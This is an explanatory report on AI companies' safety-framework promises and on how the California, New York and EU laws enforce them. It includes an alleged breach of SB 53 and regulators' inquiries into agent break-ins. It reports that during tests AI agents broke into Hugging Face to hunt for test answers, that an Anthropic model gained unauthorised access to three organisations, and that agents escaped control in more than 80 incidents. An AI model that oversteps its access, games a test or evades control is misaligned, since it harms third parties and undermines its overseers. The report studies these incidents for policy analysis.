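Broken promises get more coverage than kept ones. When an engineer refuses a colleague's unnecessary request for access to the model weights, or a team finishes its tests on time, journalists have nothing to report. The promises below are well known partly because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate what share of promises AI companies keep. The costs given are rough judgements because the companies have not published them.

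| Promise | Date | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders check? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready | September 2023 | Very high | Partly; the policy was public, but Anthropic ran the tests | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Anthropic would add stricter safeguards for more dangerous models | September 2023 | Moderate | Partly; outsiders could test the filters but not the internal security | In place from May 2025, with a narrower security standard |
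| Anthropic would limit access to model weights | September 2023 | Moderate | No | Unknown; Anthropic says the October 2026 intrusion did not reach them |
| OpenAI would give 20% of its 2023 computing power to research on controlling advanced AI | July 2023 | High | No | Reportedly far short when the team closed in 2024 |
| Google would publish a report with each significant new model | July 2023 | Low | Yes | 22 days late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
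| OpenAI would require safeguards while developing a Critical model | April 2025 | High; weeks of slower work on Astra | Mostly through OpenAI's own statements | Applied to Astra in August 2026 |
| OpenAI would hold its models to internal alignment standards | No single public date | Moderate; a cancelled launch | Not at the time | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved in September 2026 |

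## Early evidence from laws that require AI safety frameworks

Until 2026, an AI company that ignored its own safety framework risked bad publicity but, in practice, no fine. That changed on 1 January 2026, when a California law began requiring the largest AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union regulates the most capable models directly.

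A law can require a company to publish a safety framework, to follow the one it publishes, or to reach a set level of safety. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outsiders will test each new model for 30 days before release. If the law only requires publication, the company complies by publishing that promise. If the law also requires the company to follow its framework, it must have the tests done. If the law sets a level of safety, the model must meet a standard the government chose, whatever the company promised. California and New York require companies to publish a framework and follow it. The EU goes part of the way towards setting a level of safety.

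### What the laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a framework for preventing catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The framework must address ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights and the company's internal use of its own models.

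The company decides what to promise on each topic. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The clause doesn't require the justification to come first, so a company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the new rule and then publish its justification.

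New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, but differences remain, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. According to a law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies, charge them for its costs and write detailed rules. Those rules could make vague duties more precise. But the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90% before anyone had to comply, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has also passed a law of this kind, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

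The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework, and to hold back or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable. As in the Seoul commitments, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can question their conclusions.

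| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, systemic-risk models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the company publish a framework? | Yes | Yes | No; code signatories give one to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
| Must it follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Code signatories agree to |
| Is there a set level of safety? | No | No | Partly; companies must reduce risks and have "adequate" security, but the Act gives no figures |
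| Who checks? | Attorney General | New office in the financial regulator | AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; powers to fine August 2026 |

A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a $1 million California fine would hardly discourage it from breaking a promise that would cost it weeks of sales to keep. The largest EU fine for the same company would be $600 million. In the Gordon and Loeb model, a firm that bears too little of the harm spends nothing on preventing it, and California's fine may be too small to change that.

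New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and California's SB 53 has nearly the same sentence, so neither law is presented as a guarantee of safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, in which companies are trusted to design their own precautions and government bodies have the power to verify what the companies report.

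### Who published and who signed

SB 53 mostly made existing practice a legal requirement. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, and METR counted twelve frameworks in the month before the law took effect. Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework in June 2026, but the law would require one only if their revenue exceeded $500 million.

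In December 2025, Anthropic issued a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise to pause, as a separate, voluntary policy. Having separate documents lets a company experiment with ambitious promises without risking a fine each time it falls short, but it also lets the company make its most impressive promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

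Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but by refusing to sign, it avoided more detailed promises that regulators could hold it to.

The code may also have broadened the range of risks companies look for. It requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation, a risk similar to the one OpenAI had removed from its framework's critical risks in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code appeared. The timing suggests that the code influenced DeepMind, but the company had also been researching manipulation and might have added the threshold anyway.

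### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first release the company treated as "High" risk for hacking, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level (OpenAI, *GPT-5.3-Codex*).

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law, which OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Once a model's hacking ability reaches High, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

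OpenAI replied that it had complied. It argued that the safeguards are necessary only if a model can also work on its own for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests.

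The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model already led the rankings for working independently and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute shows how much the law depends on how the company words its own framework. If the framework had clearly required both conditions, there would have been little to dispute, and OpenAI would not have had to do anything more. The case could also discourage caution. OpenAI rated the model High without being sure, which exposed it to the accusation. Another company in that position might choose the lower rating so that its framework would not yet require the safeguards it could be accused of omitting.

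### The Hugging Face break-in

A more serious failure followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days. The agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

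Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Under the law, a company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can also be reportable, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The state could still seek a fine if OpenAI had broken a promise in its framework about testing models safely, so enforcement also depends partly on how precisely the framework is worded.

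California turned to older laws instead. In August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection law. They cited press reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many tests running at once. If those reports are right, they support the capability explanation, although OpenAI decided how many tests to run. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a legal demand for information.

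California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. Xinhua reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

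The possible fine depends on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of incident over the same period, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed. OpenAI may dispute the comparison in court.

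### Europe's inquiries and the research exemption

Before August 2026, European officials could ask AI companies for information but could not compel them to provide it. In spring 2026 they wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began, IAPP reported. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, and it can fine a company just for refusing or giving inaccurate answers, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

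The Commission used the new powers within a month. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies. By mid-October it was also looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

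Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because both break-ins happened during tests and the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption sensibly spares researchers from needing a regulator's approval for every experiment. But if it covers these cases, a company could test a dangerous model carelessly for months and have no duties under the Act until it tried to sell the model.

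The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Its case would be stronger if a model was already on sale or employees were using it for ordinary work, because the company would then find it harder to describe the model as just an experiment. The companies may also point out that the Hugging Face break-in happened before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties had applied for almost a year. California's law avoids part of the dispute over internal research by requiring frameworks to cover internal use.

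### Whether companies now promise less

The threat of a fine might make companies take more care over their promises, or it might lead their lawyers to remove any promise that could be used against them. SB 53 gives companies a reason to remove such promises. Suppose company A promises 30 days of outside testing and does 20, while company B promises only to "consider" outside testing and does none. Only company A has broken the law, although its model is better tested.

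Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but this only weakly supports the second expectation. The promise was in its voluntary policy rather than its compliance framework, and Anthropic gave other reasons for withdrawing it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI loosened their frameworks in February and April 2025, before California's governor signed the law. Fear of liability under the EU's Act, which already existed, could have played some part, but neither company gave it as a reason. Meta's refusal to sign the code is clearer evidence, because Meta cited legal uncertainty.

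OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026 is the best evidence for the first expectation. By then the law required the company to follow its framework, and it did so even though this put it at some disadvantage. However, it was also under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in a month earlier, and its staff may simply have thought the model was dangerous. One case isn't enough to tell how much each of these motives mattered.

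Competition is another reason to doubt that SB 53 will secure the most expensive promises. SB 53 allows fines for missing documents, misleading statements or unreported incidents, but it requires a company to pause only if the company's own framework does. A company that promises no pause can therefore gain an advantage by carrying on while others stop, without being fined for it. A law that required every company to pause at the same danger level would remove that advantage.

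Legal powers have so far drawn more information out of companies, but there is no clear case of a company keeping a burdensome promise because of the law. There is somewhat more evidence that companies limit or reinterpret their obligations, as in Meta's refusal and OpenAI's reading of its framework. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for these models has yet led to a fine. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the Commission's powers for four, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

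Researchers could test the second expectation by comparing how often companies above and below California's $500 million threshold change "will" to "may" in their frameworks. Starting in January 2027, California must also publish a yearly summary of serious incidents. An empty summary would be hard to interpret, because a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not have to appear in it.
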